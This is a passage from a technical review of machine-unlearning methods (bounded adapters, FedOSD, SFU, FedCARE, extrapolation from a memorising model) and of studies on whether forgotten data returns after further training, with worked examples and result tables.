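W = W₀ + φ(ABᵀ)

The function acts on each entry separately and is either tanh(x) or sin(ωx), with ω = 100. However large A and B become, no weight in W can move more than 1 from its original value.

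This is also a bound on distance, but it confines the weights to a very large box instead of a ball. One matrix in a perceptron block of a Llama model with seven billion weights has 4,096 × 11,008 entries. If every entry moved by 1, that matrix alone would move an L2 distance of about 6,700. The box is therefore probably too large to be what preserves the model's usefulness.

The shape of φ may matter more. Tanh flattens out, so when an entry of ABᵀ reaches 3, only 1% of the gradient still reaches A and B, and ascent can settle on the flat part. The sine peaks at an entry of about 0.016 and then turns down, so steady ascent on that weight would push the entry back towards the peak from either side, and ascent can settle there.

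The method needs a retain set because it combines ascent with descent on that set. It also works only with adapters, since applying φ directly to the pretrained weights would overwrite what the model had learned.

With 10% of the TOFU authors removed from Phi-1.5, ordinary adapters gave a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵ and a utility of 0.28. Tanh adapters gave a forget quality of 0.34 and a utility of 0.49, and sine adapters gave 0.94 and 0.52. Garg and colleagues also tried an unbounded ReLU adapter, and utility collapsed to 0.02, but this is a poor control because a ReLU adapter can only increase weights. Their method clearly outperforms ordinary adapters, which is the more informative comparison.

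The headline figure of 0.94 calls for caution. The paper also reports five runs in the same setting, with a mean of 0.722 and a standard deviation of 0.021, so 0.94 is about ten standard deviations above the mean. ME+GD, a rival method with ordinary adapters, scored 0.786 with the same utility. For the largest model tested, which has 70 billion weights, the paper's text gives forget qualities of 0.85 to 0.92, but its table shows 0.42 to 0.48.

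Unlearning with sine adapters can still go too far. On MUSE, the score for forgotten knowledge fell to 5.2, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model, and the score for retained knowledge fell from 55.2 to 42.1. On TOFU, the choice of loss made little difference once the weights were bounded. Replacing cross-entropy with the inverted hinge loss raised mean forget quality from 0.722 to 0.732, which was not statistically significant.

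### Removing the harmful part of each step

A small step increases the loss on retained data in proportion to the step's inner product with the gradient of that loss, so a developer who knows the gradient can remove the part of the step that causes the increase.

Suppose the gradient on the forget set is (4, 2), the gradient on the retain set is (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. A plain ascent step raises the forget loss by about 0.1 × (4² + 2²) = 2.0 and the retain loss by about 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6. The part of (4, 2) that lies along (1, 1) is

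(6/2) × (1, 1) = (3, 3)

Subtracting it leaves (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). The corrected step raises the forget loss by only 0.2, but to a first approximation the retain loss doesn't change.

FedOSD does this for all the remaining clients at once. If g is the target client's gradient under the new loss and the rows of G are the other clients' gradients, the model moves in the direction

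−(g − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁺Gg)

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which works even when some of the clients' gradients overlap completely. The server then stretches the step to the original length of g. In the example, (1, −1) would become about (3.16, −3.16), and the forget loss would rise by 0.63 instead of 0.2. But stretching a step also magnifies the harm from curvature. If the retain loss has a curvature of 10 in this direction, the shorter step raises it by 0.1 and the stretched one by 1.0.

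Pan and colleagues tested each half of FedOSD separately, with ten clients that each held half of the classes. The table repeats the earlier comparison and adds results for the new loss alone and for the full method. It shows accuracy on the retained clients' data after the unlearning phase. Backdoor accuracy was again 0% in every case.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
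| Distance bound | 17.8% | 38.8% | 26.5% |
| Perpendicular steps only | 16.3% | 22.4% | 1.4% |
| New loss only | 31.7% | 39.1% | 26.7% |
| Both (FedOSD) | 80.6% | 60.2% | 39.9% |

On the two photographic datasets, the new loss alone did almost exactly as well as the distance bound. Perpendicular steps alone did worse because nine retained clients provide only nine gradients, so the rule excludes at most nine directions and leaves ascent free to move in all the others. The rule also protects only the clients' average losses, and only to first order. Small steps and a weakening ascent gradient make that approximation much more accurate, which is probably why the new loss and perpendicular steps work so well together.

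Requiring steps to do more than stay perpendicular can prevent unlearning. When Pan and colleagues chose directions that also lowered the retained clients' losses, accuracy didn't suffer, but the backdoor remained 83.5% effective on Fashion-MNIST and 33.1% effective on CIFAR-10.

With FedOSD, the departing client can no longer unlearn on its own, because every remaining client has to compute a gradient in every unlearning round. These tests used up to 100 rounds.

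### Protecting layer inputs

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace based Federated Unlearning*, constrain the update using the inputs to each layer instead of the clients' losses. They object that an L2 ball gives no effective guarantee of performance, which their method, SFU, is meant to provide. A change ΔW in a layer's weights leaves its output for an input x unchanged if ΔW x = 0. If this holds in every layer for a retained example, the model's output for that example stays the same however large the step, which an update perpendicular to the gradients of the clients' losses doesn't guarantee.

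There may be no weight change that is harmless to every retained input. For example, if the retained inputs to a layer with two inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 0), they span the whole plane, so any weight change alters the layer's output for at least one of them. SFU therefore protects only the main directions in a sample of the retained inputs. The developer chooses how much of the sample's variation these directions cover. Covering more strengthens the guarantee but leaves fewer directions available for forgetting.

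The 2023 experiments compared SFU with ascent whose updates were clipped. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then backdoor accuracy, before any recovery training:

| Dataset and network | Before | Clipped ascent | SFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.3% / 91.3% | 92.3% / 19.3% | 99.3% / 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72.8% / 99.4% | 57.5% / 0.4% | 57.8% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.1% / 98.3% | 73.6% / 66.0% | 44.6% / 0% |
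| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 37.5% / 97.8% | 20.1% / 1.4% | 36.3% / 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 39.7% / 90.4% | 37.6% / 6.7% | 26.8% / 0% |

SFU removed the backdoor every time, and on MNIST it lost almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet it lost 31 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a performance guarantee. When Pan and colleagues tested SFU on Fashion-MNIST with the same mix of classes at every client, retained accuracy dropped to 16.9% after unlearning. They note that SFU protects only a subset of the remaining clients' inputs.

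SFU also weakens the privacy that federated learning is supposed to offer, because clients send the inputs to the first layer, which are their own records. Each client first multiplies these inputs by a random factor, but for an image this only changes the brightness. Pan and colleagues conclude that an attacker could easily recover the data.

*Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised SFU that keeps ascent perpendicular to the other clients' gradient-descent directions. The clients send gradient information after one round of local training. The 2023 results may not apply to this version.

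### Correcting only the steps that do harm

FedCARE corrects a step only if its direction would raise the retained loss. In the ten-point example, FedOSD's rule, applied strictly, would leave the weight at 1, because with a single weight the only step perpendicular to the retained gradient has length zero. FedCARE's rule allows ascent on the point at 10 as long as that direction also lowers the loss on the nine retained points. With a step of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 0.1 and then to −0.89, where the correction cancels any further ascent because it would raise the retained loss. With smaller steps, the weight would stop closer to 0, the retained value.

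This is better than any fixed radius can achieve, because the rule determines the stopping point from the retained data. But the example is unusually favorable, because with many weights, ascent can continue in directions the retained gradient doesn't rule out.

Because FedCARE uses artificial images, the other clients do not have to compute gradients during unlearning. However, the server trains the image generator using the global model, which still contains the target client's influence. The images may carry some of that influence too, in which case the correction would preserve part of what ascent should remove.

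Li and colleagues tested FedCARE on CIFAR-10 with ten clients that held very different mixes of classes. The results include a recovery stage after the ascent:

| Method | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on the departed client's classes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 81.6% | 78.6% | 7,892 s |
| FedOSD | 83.1% | 73.3% | 487 s |
| FedCARE | 81.3% | 78.5% | 125 s |

FedCARE came very close to the retrained model, while FedOSD lowered accuracy on the departed client's classes about five points too far. Without the correction, accuracy on those classes fell to 67.0%, so the correction also limited overshooting. The developers ran these tests of their own method, and the tests did not include the distance bound.

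### Memorising first and then moving the other way

Huang and colleagues avoid ascent by training the model to remember the forget set even better. They continue ordinary descent on that set, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. Then they move the original weights w away from the resulting weights w_mem:

w_forget = w + α(w − w_mem)

The extrapolation factor α sets how far the new model is from the original. With α = 1, the original is halfway between the new model and the memorising model.

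The argument for this treats a network's outputs as changing linearly with its weights, so that if a move leaves the retained outputs unchanged, the opposite move does too. This is only approximately true of real networks. If the retained loss has no slope at the original model, the harm from moving along a line grows with the square of the distance, so at α = 4 it is about 16 times the harm at w_mem. Huang and colleagues prove that the memorising stage converges without collapse, but their theorem doesn't cover the extrapolated model, which is the one the developer would use.

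The ten-point example shows what has become of the stopping problem. Descent on the point at 10, without the penalty, moves the weight from 1 towards 10:

| Descent steps | Memorised weight | Factor that gives 0 | Result with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.11 | −2.6 |
| 10 | 6.86 | 0.17 | −22.4 |
| Until it settles | 10 | 0.11 | −35 |

After one step and with α = 1, the result is 0.1, the same point one ascent step would reach. The right α depends on how long the model has been memorising, and it can't be determined from the forget set. The final distance from the original model is α times the distance to w_mem, so choosing α means choosing how far to move along a fixed line.

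The results on MUSE, with Llama-2-7B, show how hard the choice is. In the table, the verbatim score measures how much of the forgotten articles' wording the model reproduces, and the privacy score is zero for the retrained model:

| α | Verbatim score | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 56.2 | −93.1 |
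| 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |

To match the retrained model, α would have to be between 0.5 and 1 for forgotten knowledge, between 1 and 2 for the verbatim score, and between 4 and 8 for the privacy score. On TOFU, forget quality with the same model was highest, at 0.06, when α was 4, and fell to 0.03 when α was 8. Huang and colleagues use 4 as their default and treat lower scores on forgotten material as better, even when those scores are far below the retrained model's.

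They also compared directions in weight space. The change from the original model to the memorising one was almost opposite to the change made by negative preference optimization, a form of ascent. Extrapolating away from the memorising model therefore moves the weights in much the same direction as negative preference optimization does.

The proposal therefore still requires the developer to limit how far the model moves, now by choosing the extrapolation factor, but this is easier to manage. Extrapolation moves the model exactly as far as the developer specifies, whereas ascent can move it too far between checks. Trying another factor requires no further training, and computing five models with different factors took 4.7 seconds. On MUSE, extrapolation also preserved retained knowledge far better than plain ascent, which reduced it to zero.

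### The methods compared

Every method in the table has at least one setting whose best value depends on the unknown retrained model. The number of steps and the learning rate matter for all of them, so the last column lists only the other main settings.

| Method | What it limits | Retained data needed | What the developer must tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance bound (2022) | L2 distance from the reference model | Only for post-training | Radius δ and stopping threshold τ |
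| Negative preference optimization | The loss, through a pull that fades | Optional, but important for larger forget sets | β and the weight on the retain loss |
| Inverted hinge loss | The loss | Yes, in its usual combination with descent | The balance between forgetting and retaining |
| Label smoothing | Nothing directly | Similar examples or safe replies | Smoothing rate r and number of substitutes |
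| Bounded adapters | The change in each adapted perceptron weight | Yes | The function, its frequency ω and the strength of forgetting |
| SFU (2023) | Direction, using layer inputs | A sample of layer inputs from the other clients | How much of the inputs' variation to protect |
| FedOSD | The loss and the direction | Gradients from the other clients in every round | No further setting for the ascent |
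| FedCARE | Direction, when a step would do harm | Artificial images during ascent, real data for recovery | The image generator |
| Memorise, then extrapolate | The length of the final move | Yes, for the penalty | Extrapolation factor α |

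## Whether staying close to the original makes forgetting easier to undo

The distance bound protects what a model learned from the retained data by keeping it close to a model that still works. But closeness may also preserve the knowledge that ascent is meant to remove. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that unlearned models that stayed close to the original were more likely to recover, or "relearn", the forgotten data after a little further training, even when that training included none of it.

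### Forgotten pictures that come back

Siddiqui and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. In one test they tried to remove 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of the class. They chose atypical pictures, which a model often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. The model retrained without the removed pictures was almost perfect on typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes, so accuracy on those would not have shown whether an unlearned model had recovered them. It got slightly under half of the atypical ones right.

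Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the 500 pictures to be forgotten to about 50%, the same as the retrained model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on the retain set alone. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, but some of the unlearned models climbed to nearly 100%. NegGrad+, which combines ascent with descent, was one of the methods whose forgetting this training undid. None of the 500 pictures was in the further training, so the extra accuracy must have come from traces that unlearning had left in the weights.

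A simple membership inference attack did not detect these traces. It was right 52.2% of the time on the retrained model and 51.6% of the time on a model from SCRUB, a method that pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. By this measure SCRUB had worked, but its model was among those that recovered almost completely.

The methods that failed this way had generally moved the weights only a short L2 distance from the original model, while methods that moved them further tended to resist better. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase this distance. One, Weight Distortion, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains on the retain set. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves the model by about √11,000,000 × 0.02, or 66. The same noise would move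 the digit classifier from the 2022 experiments by about 26, nearly four times the estimated radius of its ball. A bound like the one in the 2022 method would therefore rule out one of the most resistant methods in this study.

The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. After one pass of unlearning and some further training, the Weight Distortion model classified 61% of the forgotten pictures correctly, still more than the retrained model did. Its test accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 93.7% for a model that had forgotten nothing.

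Distance from the original model did not always help, either. A method that directly rewards distance was very resistant on ResNet-18 but vulnerable on the larger ResNet-34. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect the cause was the settings, which they reused from ResNet-18. The methods also differ in many ways besides distance, so the comparison does not establish that distance causes the resistance.

### Small moves that do more damage than large ones

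In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models, using the TOFU benchmark of invented authors. They measured forgetting by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer an evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the evaluator must supply the first 15 words of a 20-word answer, the extraction strength is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. Lower values mean less of the text is recoverable.

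The table gives averages over three sizes of forget set for LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The last two columns show the same models after further training on retained data. Selective Pruning is an earlier method that sets weights to zero if they matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

| Model | Distance from original | Utility | Extraction strength | Utility after further training | Extraction strength after further training |
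|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 3.0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.597 | 0.063 |
| Plain ascent | 0.875 | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.598 | 0.284 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.748 | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.603 | 0.215 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.521 | 0.171 |

Distance is a very poor measure of damage here. Ascent moved the weights by 0.875 and lost two thirds of the model's utility, while pruning moved them 138 times as far and kept most of the utility. Pruning also moved the model about 160 times as far as negative preference optimization did, yet the two ended with almost identical utility and extraction strength. Pruning resisted relearning better, however, as Siddiqui and colleagues would expect.

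Ascent's average utility of 0.199 comes from one usable model and two collapsed ones. Utility was 0.594 after removing 1% of the authors, 0.002 after 5% and 0.000 after 10%. The 5% model was 0.936 from the original, while the retrained models were between 2.8 and 3.3 away. A distance bound of 1 would therefore have allowed a collapsed model and excluded every retrained one.

Pruning covers a large distance because it removes whole weights. It set about 5% of the perceptron weights, roughly 40 million, to zero, and the distance of 120.6 implies that these weights were typically about 0.019 in size. Ascent changed the average weight by only about 0.00003, but all its changes combined to raise the same loss. This is consistent with the smoothness bound, which doesn't imply that a longer move does more harm.

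The same thing happens among methods that make small changes everywhere. When 10% of the authors were removed from a model with three billion weights, negative preference optimization moved the weights by 2.56 and kept a utility of 0.674. Ascent moved them by 2.04 and reduced utility to zero.

### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues propose a different predictor of relearning, the forget–retain alignment gap. For each weight, they compare how strong its input is on forgotten text and on retained text:

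forget importance = |W| · x_f / x_r

retain importance = |W| · x_r / x_f

Here W is the original weight, and x_f and x_r are the strengths of its input on the two kinds of text. They then square the change that unlearning made to each weight and measure how closely the pattern of changes matches each pattern of importance. The score is

cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retain importance, squared change)

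where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers.

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first has an input strength of 2 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and the second has 1 on forgotten text and 2 on retained text. The forget importances are 2 and 0.5, and the retain importances are 0.5 and 2. An update that changes only the first weight scores 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73, one that changes both equally scores zero, and one that changes only the second scores −0.73. Doubling the size of an update doesn't affect its score.

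The gradient on a weight is proportional to the weight's input, so training can change the weight only when that input is active. If unlearning changes weights whose inputs are close to zero on retained text, later training on retained text will barely change them, and the effect of unlearning will last. This is a first-order argument, and it is weaker if the later training includes forgotten text.

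Chen and colleagues compared both predictors with the amount of forgotten material that returned after training on a mixture of forgotten and retained text. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1, meaning that a higher score always went with less relearning:

| Models compared | Distance | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| One billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
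| Three billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All except those from their own pruning method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last row matters because the paper's own method prunes weights by nearly the same criterion as the score, so including that method could have inflated the correlation. Leaving it out hardly changed the correlation.

The evidence is narrow. The 30 models come from only five methods, each applied to three forget sets in two models, so they are not 30 independent tests. Chen and colleagues excluded collapsed models, and plain ascent doesn't appear to be among the five methods. They acknowledge that the score is much better at separating pruning from methods that make small changes to every weight than at ranking those methods against each other. Ascent also makes small changes to every weight, so a developer probably can't use the score to predict which of two ascent runs will produce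 longer-lasting forgetting.

The result also depends on how one defines importance. When Chen and colleagues substituted Fisher information, a common measure based on squared gradients, the correlation on the smaller model changed sign, from −0.92 to +0.57.

Their clearest evidence that distance is a poor test of robust unlearning comes from a control with no unlearning. They added random noise to a model with 14 billion weights, which moved it a distance of about 404 from the original. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and further training did not raise it. The model had little to recover because it had forgotten almost nothing, so using either distance or lack of recovery as the test would wrongly class it as robustly unlearned.

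### The same risk in post-training

These studies use further training on retained data as a test, but the 2022 method also uses it to repair a model. In the study by Chen and colleagues, this training raised the ascent model's utility from 0.199 to 0.598, slightly above the retrained model's. It also raised extraction strength from 0.086 to 0.284, more than four times the retrained model's.

The separate forget sets suggest why:

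| Authors removed by ascent | Utility before and after further training | Extraction strength before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.594 → 0.601 | 0.187 → 0.185 |
| 5% | 0.002 → 0.596 | 0.039 → 0.276 |
| 10% | 0.000 → 0.596 | 0.033 → 0.392 |

The forgotten material came back only where ascent had ruined the model. A model that outputs gibberish can't produce an answer even if its weights still hold most of the information needed. Once further training restores its ability to write, it can use that information. The low extraction strength after ascent was therefore largely due to the model's collapse.

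The 2022 method of Halimi and colleagues also damages the model by ascent and then repairs it by further training. Nothing in the method prevents the repair from restoring the forgotten data too. The other researchers' tests in which the backdoor returned show that this can happen, but how often it happens with ordinary records is unknown. The TOFU models are far larger than the digit classifier, and their ascent had no distance bound.

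In FedOSD, the method by Pan and colleagues, each remaining client checks during post-training whether its update would bring the model closer to the original and, if so, removes the part that would. Li and colleagues give a similar condition for what they call rollback:

(w_recovered − w_unlearned) · (w_original − w_unlearned) > 0

The repair has moved the model at least partly towards the original. To prevent this, FedCARE has the remaining clients train only the output layer and keep the layers that compute features as ascent left them. The server also removes any part of the combined update that points back towards the original output layer.

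These rules can block a correct repair. In the ten-point example, the original weight is 1 and the retrained weight is 0. Ascent in a ball of radius 2 around the reference model ends at −1.1. To reach 0 from there, the model has to move towards the original, which both rules forbid. In a model with many weights, the rules still allow movement in other directions, but some movement back towards the original is desirable after an overshoot. Distance from the original can't distinguish this movement from relearning, but a comparison with the retrained model can.

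### What a backdoor test can miss

A planted pattern makes removal easy to see, but it may also make removal more likely to last.

Post-training on images without the pattern should hardly affect weights that respond only to the pattern, because their inputs are inactive on those images. If ascent has disabled these weights, they will tend to stay disabled. But an ordinary record shares most of its features with the retained data, so post-training will rebuild those features.

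The backdoor's false labels also make it harder to relearn. In the backdoor test, the model is meant to forget that a stamped 3 is a 9, and the remaining clients train it to call a 3 a 3. An unusual picture of an aeroplane has the correct label, so when the remaining clients train on their own aeroplanes, they push the model towards the forgotten answer. If a backdoor doesn't return during post-training, that is therefore weak evidence that ordinary records will stay forgotten. Its return is a more serious warning, because it happens despite these obstacles.

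Average accuracy on the departed client's records could also fail to reveal the problem. Suppose a client had 12,000 images, 120 of them atypical, and a retrained model would correctly classify half of the atypical images and all the others. It would score 99.5%, while a model that had recovered every forgotten image would score 100%. A difference of half a percentage point is easy to overlook.

Khalil and colleagues' tests on ordinary images don't settle the question, because the final score could be the same whether the data came back during post-training or ascent never removed it. To find out which happened, a researcher would have to measure accuracy on the client's atypical records before ascent, after ascent and after post-training, and compare each result with a retrained model's accuracy.

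### What the speed of relearning measures

Another way to look for leftover influence is to train an unlearned model on the forget set again and measure how quickly it learns. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn this into a score by adding up how far the loss is above its lowest possible value at every step:

delay = Σ (loss at step t − lowest possible loss)

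A model that still contains much of the forgotten data should relearn it quickly and so have a low delay. Tran and Woo therefore treat a high delay as a sign of good unlearning and design a method to maximise it.

A longer delay doesn't necessarily mean better unlearning, because the delay also depends on the starting loss, which ascent can raise without limit. In the ten-point example, descent on the removed point with a step of 0.1 gives a delay of about 213 from the original weight of 1 and 263 from the retrained weight of 0. From −1.1, where the bounded ascent ended, the delay is 324, so the model that overshot the retrained weight gets the best score. Tran and Woo found something similar in an image classifier. SalUn, a rival method, had a high delay, but after removing 30% of the data its accuracy on the retain set was only 57%, compared with 93% for the retrained model. It therefore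 makes more sense to aim for the retrained model's delay than for the highest possible one.

Even a retrained model can learn the forgotten data quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that removing all information about some data doesn't guarantee slow recovery. They measure information by statistical dependence, which is zero if nothing about the data can be inferred from the model. Two models can contain equally little information and still learn at very different speeds, because speed depends on how a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. They construct a case where a model with no information about the target recovers it in a single step.

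In the ten-point example, too, the retrained weight of 0 contains no trace of the removed point, but one descent step of size 1 on that point moves the weight to 10. The speed of relearning therefore does not prove whether a model retained anything.

Rosati and colleagues argue that any guarantee of slow recovery also needs assumptions about the training that might follow, but they don't conclude that removal is useless. This requirement mainly concerns developers who publish a model's weights and want to prevent others from restoring a dangerous ability.

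A hospital that leaves a federation has a different concern, and the test by Siddiqui and colleagues suits it better. They trained the unlearned models further on data that contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the models' extra accuracy can't come from quickly learning those pictures as new material. The retrained model received the same training and did not improve.
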